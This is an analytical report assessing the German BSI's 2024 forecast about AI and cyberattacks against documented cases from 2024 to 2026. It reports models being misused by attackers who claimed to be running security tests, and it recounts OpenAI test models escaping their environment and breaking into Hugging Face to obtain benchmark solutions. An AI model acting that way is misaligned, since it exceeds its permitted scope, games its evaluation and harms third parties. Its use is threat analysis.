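# The German BSI's April 2024 forecast of AI's effect on cyber threats, and how it held up

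## What the BSI report said in April 2024

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, or BSI) is the German government's cybersecurity agency. In April 2024 it published a short paper on how artificial intelligence was changing cyberattacks. The BSI judged that AI was making attacks easier to start, faster and larger in scale. It also forecast that AI systems able to break into computer networks entirely on their own were unlikely to appear in the near future. That forecast can now be checked against more than two and a half years of attacks.

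### The agency and the paper

The BSI is based in Bonn. According to its annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2024* (2024), its staff watch for attacks on public bodies, companies and private citizens, work on prevention, and cooperate with the police. Claudia Plattner was the agency's president when the April 2024 report appeared and still held the post two years later, when the news agency dpa quoted her in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

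The BSI's *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024) is dated 23 April 2024 and numbered version 1.0. In the abstract, the BSI explains that it wrote the paper because AI was already affecting both attackers and defenders, and nobody yet knew the limits of the new models or how disruptive they would be. A press release followed on 30 April, which the regional technology network Silicon Saxony reprinted in English as *BSI: How AI is changing the cyber threat landscape* (2024). According to that text, the paper aimed to identify AI applications that attackers could already use and to assess how the threat might develop. The news site heise online had exclusive access to the paper, and its article *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks* quotes many of the findings.

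### How an attack unfolds

An attack for money usually has several stages. The attacker first chooses a target, and the BSI observed in its 2024 annual report that attackers tend to prefer easy victims to rich ones. The attacker then does reconnaissance, mapping the victim's computers and software and looking for weak points.

Attackers break in through people or through software. They target people with social engineering, which means manipulating employees or service providers into, for example, giving up a password. Its most familiar form is phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender. Breaking in through software requires a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A one-day is a flaw that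 is already public but still open on the machine under attack, often because its operator has not installed the fix. The BSI counted an average of 78 newly public vulnerabilities a day in 2023 and received about 18 reports a month of zero-days in German vendors' products.

Once inside, the attacker spreads from the first machine to others while trying to avoid software that detects intruders. The last stage is theft or extortion. Ransomware is malicious software (malware) that encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Some groups instead copy the data and threaten to publish it. Criminals often divide these stages among themselves. Access brokers trade in stolen login details, while ransomware operators supply programs for their affiliates to use.

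Carrying out an attack takes much more than exploiting one flaw in one program. The security researcher Thorsten Holz makes this point in the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, saying that a real attacker also needs, among other things, initial access, knowledge of the network and a way around detection.

The AI systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write prose and code. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Attacks vary in how much of the work AI does. In an assisted attack, a person runs the operation and uses AI for parts of it. In a semi-autonomous attack, AI carries out much of the operation while a person chooses targets or approves steps. In an autonomous attack, AI carries out the whole intrusion with no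 person directing the steps.

In April 2024 the BSI was mostly concerned with how AI assists attackers. Four days before the date on the paper, Plattner gave a talk to Germany's digital ministers, *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung* (2024), in which one slide used "AI-assisted ransomware attacks" as its example. According to the slide, coding assistants speed up the writing of malware and reduce the knowledge it requires. AI also helps attackers analyse and exploit flaws faster, tailor the messages that deliver the malware, and sort the stolen data. The last item on the slide is that AI "supports" the victims in paying the ransom in cryptocurrency. Plattner concluded that attackers were already gaining speed and scale.

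### The findings

The BSI's broadest claim was that generative AI, especially language models, lowers the entry barriers for cyberattacks and increases their scope, speed and impact. An entry barrier is the skill, time and money a person needs to carry out an attack. The release gives no figure for how far the barriers had fallen, and one would have been hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that incident reports can rarely establish with confidence whether a trend in attacks comes from AI or from something unrelated.

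The BSI was more specific about phishing. It said that attackers with minimal knowledge of a foreign language could now produce convincing messages in it, and heise online quotes the agency as calling their quality "unprecedented". The old advice to look for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing was therefore no longer enough to spot a fraud.

The BSI reported that language models could already write simple malicious code. It had found no AI that could write advanced, previously unknown malware on its own, and none that used complicated methods to disguise its code. Software that automatically alters existing malware, which could help the malware evade scanners, was still mainly a research topic, though the BSI mentioned initial proofs of concept in its release.

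The BSI also had not seen AI independently discover and exploit zero-days. Flaws are easiest to find with access to a program's source code. When the code is secret, analysts have to reverse-engineer the finished program, and some projects were using language models to automate that work. The results varied greatly with the complexity of the code and how well its makers had disguised it, according to the BSI, as quoted by heise online.

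The BSI said AI could automate parts of an attack but not the whole. For example, attackers were already using AI to map a victim's systems and possible weak points, although well-protected systems usually detected this kind of snooping too. The same automation could also help defenders with penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The agency said researchers were working intensively on using AI as a fully automated attack tool. It expected more projects and tools but left open when any of them would get beyond the proof-of-concept stage.

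The BSI report said AI was already weakening two common defences, passwords and captchas. In a brute-force attack, a program tries one password after another, traditionally from a dictionary. Developers had begun to train models on real data from leaked databases, which makes each guess more likely to be right. Websites use captchas, which are short puzzles, to tell people from programs, but automated recognition had improved so much that the BSI saw massive problems with them as a security method.

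The BSI also reported that AI models can carry malware. A neural network consists largely of parameters, often billions of numbers, and small changes to many of them make little difference to how the model works, so an attacker can hide malware in them. The BSI knew of cases in which the parameters contained encrypted malware while the model remained almost as usable as before. It also warned that trained models downloaded from popular platforms can contain malicious code. The danger grows as more organisations adopt models they did not build.

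In the release, the BSI said AI also makes defenders more productive at generating code, finding flaws in source code, detecting malware and compiling situation reports. Plattner urged organisations to install fixes faster, harden their systems and detect attacks earlier. She said open-source projects in particular, whose code anyone can read, should use AI tools on their own code before malicious actors do. The BSI promised that an update of the paper would cover defensive uses of AI in detail.

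### The forecast and three ways to read it

Nearly all of these findings described the situation in April 2024. The main statement about the future concerned autonomous agents, and its English wording differs slightly between two sources. In heise online's quotation from the paper, agents that can "independently compromise any infrastructure" did not yet exist and were "unlikely" to exist "in the near future". In the press release, reprinted by Silicon Saxony, the BSI described malicious agents that compromise IT infrastructures "completely independently", meaning AI "that leads to complete attack automation", and called their arrival in the near future "highly unlikely".

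The word "highly" is not reliable evidence of emphasis in the original, because the press office or a translator may have added it. The heise article is a machine-assisted translation from German, and the release also had a German version. CSBW's *KI-gestützte Cyberangriffe und Verteidigungsstrategien* (2024), a factsheet from Baden-Württemberg's cybersecurity agency, cites that version. The word "unlikely" appears in both texts.

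The phrase "any infrastructure" affects the meaning more, because in English it can mean every network or just some network. The forecast therefore allows a strict, a middle and a loose reading.

On the strict reading, the BSI meant an agent that can break into any system. No human team can do that, so the forecast would be almost certain to hold, and a company could learn little from it about its own risk.

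On the middle reading, the forecast is about whole attacks, and means that no agent would soon carry out even one intrusion from start to finish without a person directing it. A single well-documented case would refute this. The release's gloss, "complete attack automation", supports this reading, as does a remark that heise online reports just before the forecast in its article, that the BSI knew of no tool automating the process from the selection of a target to the penetration of its system. The remark also shows that the agency counted choosing the victim as part of the process, but not the theft or extortion that came after. A case in which the AI gets in but steals nothing would therefore count as full automation in this sense, while one in which a person names the victim and the AI does everything else would fall slightly short.

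Read loosely, the forecast meant that AI would not soon do even most of the work of an attack. The wording gives little support for this reading, since the BSI wrote in the same release that AI could already automate parts of an attack, and AI could do most of the work without acting "completely independently". Still, a manager who saw only the words "highly unlikely" could easily have taken that reassurance from it.

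The middle reading fits the two texts best, but it leaves the word "available" ambiguous. Neither text makes clear whether the BSI meant an agent that works in a university laboratory or one that a criminal can get hold of.

The report gave no date for "near future", which could have meant six months or three years to a reader in 2024. A longer period would make the forecast bolder. The report's tone was calm, and Heise online found the BSI strikingly less alarmist than Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had published its own warning in January.

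Plattner said in the release that the BSI's assessment assumed "no significant breakthroughs in the development of AI", and especially of large language models, in the near future. She did not define a significant breakthrough or give a reason for the assumption there. Because the forecast depended on this assumption, the BSI could be wrong about autonomous agents if language models improved sharply, even if it had judged the models of April 2024 correctly.

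### What experiments had shown by then

There was only a little evidence on those models. In February 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported tests at the University of Illinois in which ten language models, each connected to tools, tried to hack websites the researchers had built. The sites contained 15 vulnerabilities of varying difficulty, and the researchers did not tell the models which one to look for. Each model had five tries per vulnerability. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 (73%), and 42.7% of its individual tries succeeded. It failed on three of the five hard vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, succeeded on one vulnerability, and the eight open-source models succeeded on none.

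The researchers then tested the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found a flaw in one of them, a site that held no personal data.

A second experiment followed in April, the month of the BSI paper. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 known flaws in real software, reproduced in an isolated environment, instead of on purpose-built websites. More than half of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries, and 40% of single tries succeeded. The other nine models exploited none. Two widely used open-source vulnerability scanners also exploited none, but that comparison is weak because the researchers could not run the scanners on several of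 the flaws and acknowledge that such scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously.

Eleven of the flaws became public after the end of GPT-4's training data, and the agent exploited nine of those, so memorised answers do not explain the result. The sample is small, however. If the 15 flaws were a random draw, which they were not, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 96%. Fang and colleagues also mention that a Google DeepMind team testing language models at about the same time got substantially worse results. They attribute the difference largely to the instructions given to the model.

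Cost is relevant to the BSI's claim about entry barriers. Fang and colleagues estimated that each successful exploit in the April experiment cost $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert's time. For the February websites, they estimated $9.81 for the agent and about $80 for a human expert. These rough figures leave out the expertise that went into building the agents, but the April agent was only 91 lines of code.

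When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate on the 15 real flaws fell from 87% to 7%. It correctly identified the vulnerability in a third of the cases but could exploit only one. This result and the one success in about 50 live websites agree well with the BSI's finding that AI was not yet discovering and exploiting unknown flaws by itself. The 73% success rate from February, also achieved without descriptions, was for flaws planted in test sites, several of them textbook types.

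The experiments also covered only part of an attack. The researchers chose the targets, which nobody was defending, and the agents did not have to spread through a network, stay hidden or extort anyone. So the results did not contradict the BSI on the strict or the middle reading. They did show that an agent could carry out one stage, exploiting a known flaw, with no person guiding the steps. Neither the press release nor heise online's article mentions the experiments, so it is unclear from them how much weight the BSI gave the results.

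The Illinois group soon followed up with teams of agents that pass messages to one another. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), these teams exploited previously unknown flaws.

In April 2024, the strongest reason for caution was the gap between GPT-4 and the other models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the number of flaws exploited rose from one to 11 out of 15 on the test websites, and from none to 13 among the real flaws. In one model generation, the agent had gone from hardly working to usually succeeding. The forecast therefore depended heavily on Plattner's assumption that no comparable jump was near.

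## Attacks in which AI helped human attackers, 2024 and 2025

Four well-documented cases from 2024 and 2025 are relevant to the BSI's claim that AI lowers entry barriers and makes attacks faster and larger. AI did more of the work in each successive case. The companies that reported them sell security software or AI models and gain from dramatic findings, so the evidence each one offered matters.

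### AI-written scripts in a French phishing campaign

In early June 2024, six weeks after the date on the BSI paper, security software from the computer maker HP stopped a French email attachment posing as an invoice. The attachment led to a chain of scripts meant to install AsyncRAT, a program that lets an attacker watch and control the victim's computer. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024) notes that the scripts contained comments describing what each line did, even for simple functions. Malware authors rarely leave such comments because they want their code to be hard to understand. From the comments, the structure of the scripts and the choice of names, HP concluded that it was "highly likely" that AI had written them.

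That is an inference from style, since HP recovered no prompts, and someone who had copied code from a tutorial might have left similar comments. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger that grades published cases by their evidence, rates this one "strong" rather than "confirmed". HP did not say how many victims there were.

The AI's part was small. AsyncRAT is free, open-source software, so the attackers needed only a way to deliver and install it, which the scripts provided. People still had to choose the recipients and use whatever access they gained. In a statement from HP (2024), its researcher Patrick Schläpfer said that such help allows novices without coding skills to launch more damaging attacks. But there is no evidence that these attackers were novices, and HP noted that they had encrypted the attachment's contents without mistakes.

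These scripts were not disguised, which fits the BSI's April statement that language models could produce simple malicious code but not code with complicated disguises. HP Wolf Security (2025) described a similar campaign from the third quarter of 2024, again with files that looked AI-written.

### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, can see what its users ask for, which is better evidence than the style of a script. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a UK-based seller who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding malicious programs from scanners cost $1,200.

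Claude wrote the encryption, the code for evading detection and the functions that stop victims from restoring their files. The seller decided what to build, guided Claude through successive versions and did the marketing. Anthropic judged that the seller appeared unable to program the encryption or fix faults without Claude, and banned the account.

Of the four cases, this one most directly supports the claim about entry barriers. But Anthropic reported no victims or sales figures, so it is unclear how much harm the kits did. Criminals could also buy or rent ransomware long before language models existed, so the barrier for buyers was already low. The change here was that AI let someone without the skills become a supplier.

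The case also shows that the BSI's finding about disguised code was out of date by early 2025. Claude was by then implementing complicated disguises, though these were already known and a person was asking for them. Another user in the same report was a Russian-speaking developer who already knew Windows well. That developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

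### Data extortion against at least 17 organisations

In the August report's main case, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic wrote that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

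The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped during live break-ins. It altered tools so security software would not recognise them. Afterwards it sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied a standing file of instructions, which included preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing.

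It is hard to tell how much the human attacker decided, because Anthropic's accounts differ. In August the company wrote that the agent made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to steal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, says that people had remained "very much in the loop" and that the attacker had begun from remote-access connections that were already compromised. The prompts and ransom notes printed in the August report are simulated, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the question, and the attack can be called semi-autonomous at most.

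Seventeen organisations in a month is a lot for one person, and Anthropic compared the effect to that of a whole criminal team. But it did not measure how much a skilled extortionist can do without AI. The instruction file contained detailed attack methods, which suggests the attacker already knew how to carry out such attacks. The case is therefore better evidence for the BSI's claims about speed and scale than for its claim about entry barriers.

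### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The attackers had built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected login details, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

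Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. People chose the targets and approved the step from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen login details, and the final selection of data to take.

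The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted both the evidence and the percentage. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders recognise the same attack. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but said nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary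 tools could have done equally well. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied to some of this in the CyberScoop article. He said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. He conceded that building the framework had been the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. The 80 to 90% figure covers tactical work, so it presumably excludes that effort.

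The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has not made public. Klein mentioned that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that they worked office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen.

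In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as "a hybrid model", with the AI coordinating the work under human direction. She found the 90% figure hard to accept. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the individual attacks trivial in the same article but thought the critics were missing the point, because the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

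Most of this dispute is about how far above half the AI's share of the work was, which does not affect the verdict on the forecast. The campaign does not refute the strict reading, since most of the roughly 30 targets were not breached. It does not refute the middle reading either, because people named each target and approved the decisive steps, and Klein himself said the attack was "not fully automatic". It refutes only the loose reading, that AI would not soon do most of the work of an attack. That reading failed 17 months after the BSI paper, and would have failed even if the AI's share had been 60%.

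### Phishing experiments

The evidence on phishing includes controlled experiments as well as cases. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, the largest experiment on personalised messages, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Their program entered each person's email address into a search engine and read the first five results. Language models then wrote a short profile and a message based on it. Of the people who received a generic phishing email, 3.9% clicked on the link, compared with 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand.

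The generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model had written them, so fluent AI prose alone did not help the attacker. Personalising the emails made them more effective and cost about $0.03 each. Czybik and colleagues report a similar result from *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with about 9,000 university employees, in which AI-written messages did as well as human-written ones but no better.

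In a smaller experiment, AI matched human experts even at writing personalised phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with human help. This is weak evidence that AI equals human experts, because the groups were small. If they were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and a measured 54% would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

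The university experiment deserves more weight because of its size. It probably understates what a determined attacker could do, since Czybik and colleagues used only open models on their own computers and did not try to optimise the messages. However, a click does not necessarily mean that an attacker has broken into a system.

Neither result supports calling the quality of AI phishing "unprecedented", since skilled people write messages that are at least as good. The BSI's claim about scale holds up better. Attackers used to reserve personalised phishing for a few valuable targets because it took so much time, but at three cents a message they can send it to far more people. The BSI's more specific claim was that AI helps people write phishing messages in a language they barely know, and the experiments did not measure that effect.

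### Whether more unskilled people attack

Four cases cannot show that more unskilled people are carrying out attacks. A few years earlier, a seller who depends on Claude might have bought a finished kit and done just as much damage. Finding out whether AI has lowered the barriers to entry requires looking at criminals in general.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of criminal forums and chat channels. They found a lot of interest in AI but no significant reduction in the skill barrier. Beginners gained little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they needed. Skilled members used AI mainly for routine programming, instead of looking things up or copying code. Newcomers also valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot is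 a poor substitute for that company. AI's clearest effects were in already highly automated areas, such as social media bots and some romance scams.

This is the best evidence against a large effect, but the three researchers studied the ordinary criminal underground and left out state groups and serious organised crime. They could also have missed people who get all the help they need from a coding agent, since those people may have less reason to post on a forum.

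A German practitioner reached a similar view from malware statistics. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Security-Kontext*, a 2026 talk by a co-founder of the security firm cirosec who also teaches at universities, reports no visible effect of AI on those statistics so far. The speaker expected AI to make attacks faster and easier to scale but not different in kind, and noted that criminals could already rent malware as a service. The statistics are evidence against a flood of new AI-written malware, but they reveal less about attacks like the extortion case, where one person with an agent and a few altered tools would add almost nothing to a count of malicious programs.

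Anthropic's data suggest the opposite. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, which suggests that less skilled users were also getting serious help.

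Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because enough was known about what their owners had done, so the sample is not random. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score is Anthropic's own and measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. Above all, everyone in the sample was already using AI, so the figures cannot show how many of them would have attacked without it.

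Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined what attackers of different abilities achieved with AI, using records that AI tools had left on the attackers' machines. It found that novices produced malicious tools that worked but did little and were hard for them to improve, while skilled attackers gained far more. This fits the forum study better than the idea that the barrier has disappeared. Through 2025, AI seems to have helped people who could already attack more than it helped complete beginners.

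That may have started to change in 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server the attacker had used. Many of the prompts were vague, and Claude itself identified exposed services, flaws they might have and ways to exploit them. This is only one attacker, but here the evidence of low skill comes from recovered sessions and from researchers who do not sell the model.

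## Attacks that AI agents carried out themselves in 2026

In the espionage campaign of September 2025, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. In several 2026 attacks, AI agents acted with less human involvement, which makes those attacks a proper test of the BSI's forecast about autonomous agents.

An attack can be fully automated without being autonomous. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) sorts security software into levels from 0 to 5. Software at levels 4 and 5 performs the same four tasks (planning, scanning, exploiting flaws and fixing them), but only level 5 counts as autonomous, and in June 2025 the paper called that level "aspirational". Whether an attack was autonomous therefore depends on what people still decided as well as on which tasks the AI performed. An expert interviewed by the VCU Wilder School, a school of government in Virginia, defined autonomy as pursuing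 an objective without a person specifying every intermediate step, which still allows a person to set the goal. The middle reading of the forecast is close to this definition, except that the BSI also counted choosing the victim as part of the process.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported a break-in "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder carried out many thousands of actions, stole login details and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. It gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

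Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. The models left their test environment and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

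OpenAI's staff had set the task and weakened the safeguards, but according to the company, the models picked Hugging Face themselves. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the incident, concluded that the agent was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported.

The evidence is better here than in any other case from 2026, because the victim and the company whose models attacked it both described what happened. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system before it knew whose models were involved. OpenAI then confirmed this. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the incident, and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Both companies could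 benefit from the story, since OpenAI sells capable models and Hugging Face's chief executive used the incident to argue for open AI development, but OpenAI had little reason to falsely admit that its models broke into another company.

The middle reading of the forecast failed here, a little under 27 months after the BSI paper. An agent carried out the whole process the BSI had described, from choosing a victim to breaking in, and no person directed the steps. The loose reading had already failed in 2025. The strict reading still holds, because breaking into one company is far from being able to break into any company.

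The case also shows how far AI had advanced since April 2024, when the BSI had not seen AI find and exploit zero-days independently. According to OpenAI, the models used stolen login details and zero-days against Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that advanced models could find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Criminals had also begun to use AI for zero-day exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Google may have stopped that attacker before a planned large-scale attack.

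There are two ways to defend the forecast against the Hugging Face case. First, the BSI referred to malicious agents in its press release, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Second, the BSI may have meant agents that criminals can get hold of, whereas one of the two models was an internal prototype and both were running with fewer refusals than usual. Neither defence works if the middle reading is taken as a statement about what AI can do, but both leave open whether criminals could do the same.

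The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists another test that ended in a real company's systems, an evaluation that Anthropic conducted with the security firm Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly reached a company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target, took credentials and opened a database containing several hundred rows of live data. This is weaker evidence of autonomy because the test's designers had accidentally named the victim.

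In September 2026 the Spanish data protection authority received a report of a data breach by an AI agent. Such a report alone does not establish how much of the attack a person directed, so this case is weak evidence for judging the forecast.

### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

A campaign that began on 25 September 2026 is better evidence about criminals. In *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine manufacturer Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. The hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online stores, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026).

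The findings come from Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at NorForge, who watched the attacks over a couple of weeks. The attackers had left more than 20 of their control panels exposed, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). Direct observation by an outsider is more convincing than an inference from the style of some code. The extent of the harm is less clear, since Reuters could not determine whether the hacker had stolen any data.

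The researchers estimated that the whole campaign cost about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is about $4 for each site attempted and at most $50 for each company breached. The hacker's agents got into roughly one site in twelve, whereas the University of Illinois agent of early 2024 had found a flaw in only one of about 50 real sites. The two sets of sites differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

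Satter wrote that the hacker "did almost none of the work". The hacker gave the agents their tasks, and the concentration on online stores suggests that a person chose the sites or at least the kind of site. If so, the campaign falls slightly short of full automation in the BSI's sense, which matters for the middle reading, although the agents did nearly everything after that. The campaign began 29 months after the BSI paper. It is another case against the loose reading, but it doesn't contradict the strict one, because more than nine in ten sites apparently resisted the attack.

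The campaign is strong evidence that criminals could get hold of such agents. The hacker used Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, so no secret model or large budget was necessary. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a separate Cairn campaign, in which other Chinese-speaking attackers gained access to or obtained data from 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations.

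The security writer Daniel Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, counted 154 open-source frameworks for AI-driven attacks. By November 2026, 14 of them had turned up in real operations by 26 groups, and seven had links to confirmed breaches.

### Google's fully automated attack

On 16 November 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its incident response unit, Mandiant, reported what they believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from end to end. Google's analysts described a system of several AI agents that found flaws, then wrote and used exploits for them "without a human in the loop" (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system worked from newly published security fixes, so its victims were probably sites that had not yet installed them.

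Data on a server the attackers had used pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. Otto's article includes no victim count or damage estimate. Google did not name a group or government. It called the attackers Russian-speaking because their code contained Russian comments, which is fairly weak evidence, since anyone can write comments in Russian.

People built the system, gave it access to language models and started it. The focus on French sites in three sectors may mean that they also limited where it could attack, but it could equally reflect which sites ran the vulnerable software. Google claims that nobody intervened during the intrusion itself.

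That claim is harder to check than the one about Hugging Face. Google found the attackers' programs and some of their victims' data. A program's design can show that it could run unattended, but it is weaker evidence that nobody was watching or correcting it during the attacks. Google also sells security services, and no victim confirms the story in Otto's account. But in April, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Sandra Joyce, Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, said fully agentic mass attacks were not yet widely observed. The company's earlier restraint makes its November finding more credible.

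If Google is right, the middle reading failed again, this time with a malicious operator. The attack must have happened before the announcement, which came nearly 31 months after the BSI paper. The strict reading is unaffected, because flaws with a published fix are among the easiest to defend against.

### Which attack was the first

Hugging Face had described an attack in almost the same words four months before Google called its own case the first. Google had not overlooked the earlier attack. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google was still saying in September that it had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack "in the wild".

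The difference is the operator's intent. Google's analysts track threat actors, meaning people or groups who attack on purpose. The Russian-speaking attackers built their system to break into other people's websites. OpenAI was running a test and did not want its models to attack anyone, so by that definition the Hugging Face intrusion had no threat actor behind it.

Otto writes that the OpenAI agent's attack did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. But according to OpenAI, the models went to Hugging Face because they expected to find the test solutions there. The attack therefore did have a specific target, although no person had chosen it.

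The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, cites a paper that calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly documented case of a fully autonomous attack. According to the paper, a person directed or at least supervised earlier incidents, whereas this one ran for about four days without human direction or supervision. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it only "one of the first".

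Reuters had also published its story about the 100 companies four weeks before Google's announcement. Google had seen attackers use Cairn against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. It did not call any of that activity fully automated, presumably because it judged that people were still assigning the work.

Both claims to be first can be true, because Hugging Face suffered the first well-documented autonomous attack and Google found the first one that a criminal had set up. The earlier date suits the BSI's forecast better. The agency explained that it meant "complete attack automation", which describes what the AI does, whatever its owner wants, and the victim has to rebuild its servers either way. A reader who gives more weight to the word "malicious" would choose November, which is four months later but doesn't change the result.

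### Weak websites and well-defended systems

Most of the sites breached in the autumn of 2026 were probably poorly protected. The presence of large companies among the victims is only weak evidence against this, because a company's online store is often separate from its internal network and a contractor may run it. Breaking into one site in twelve is also very different from being able to break into a particular site on request.

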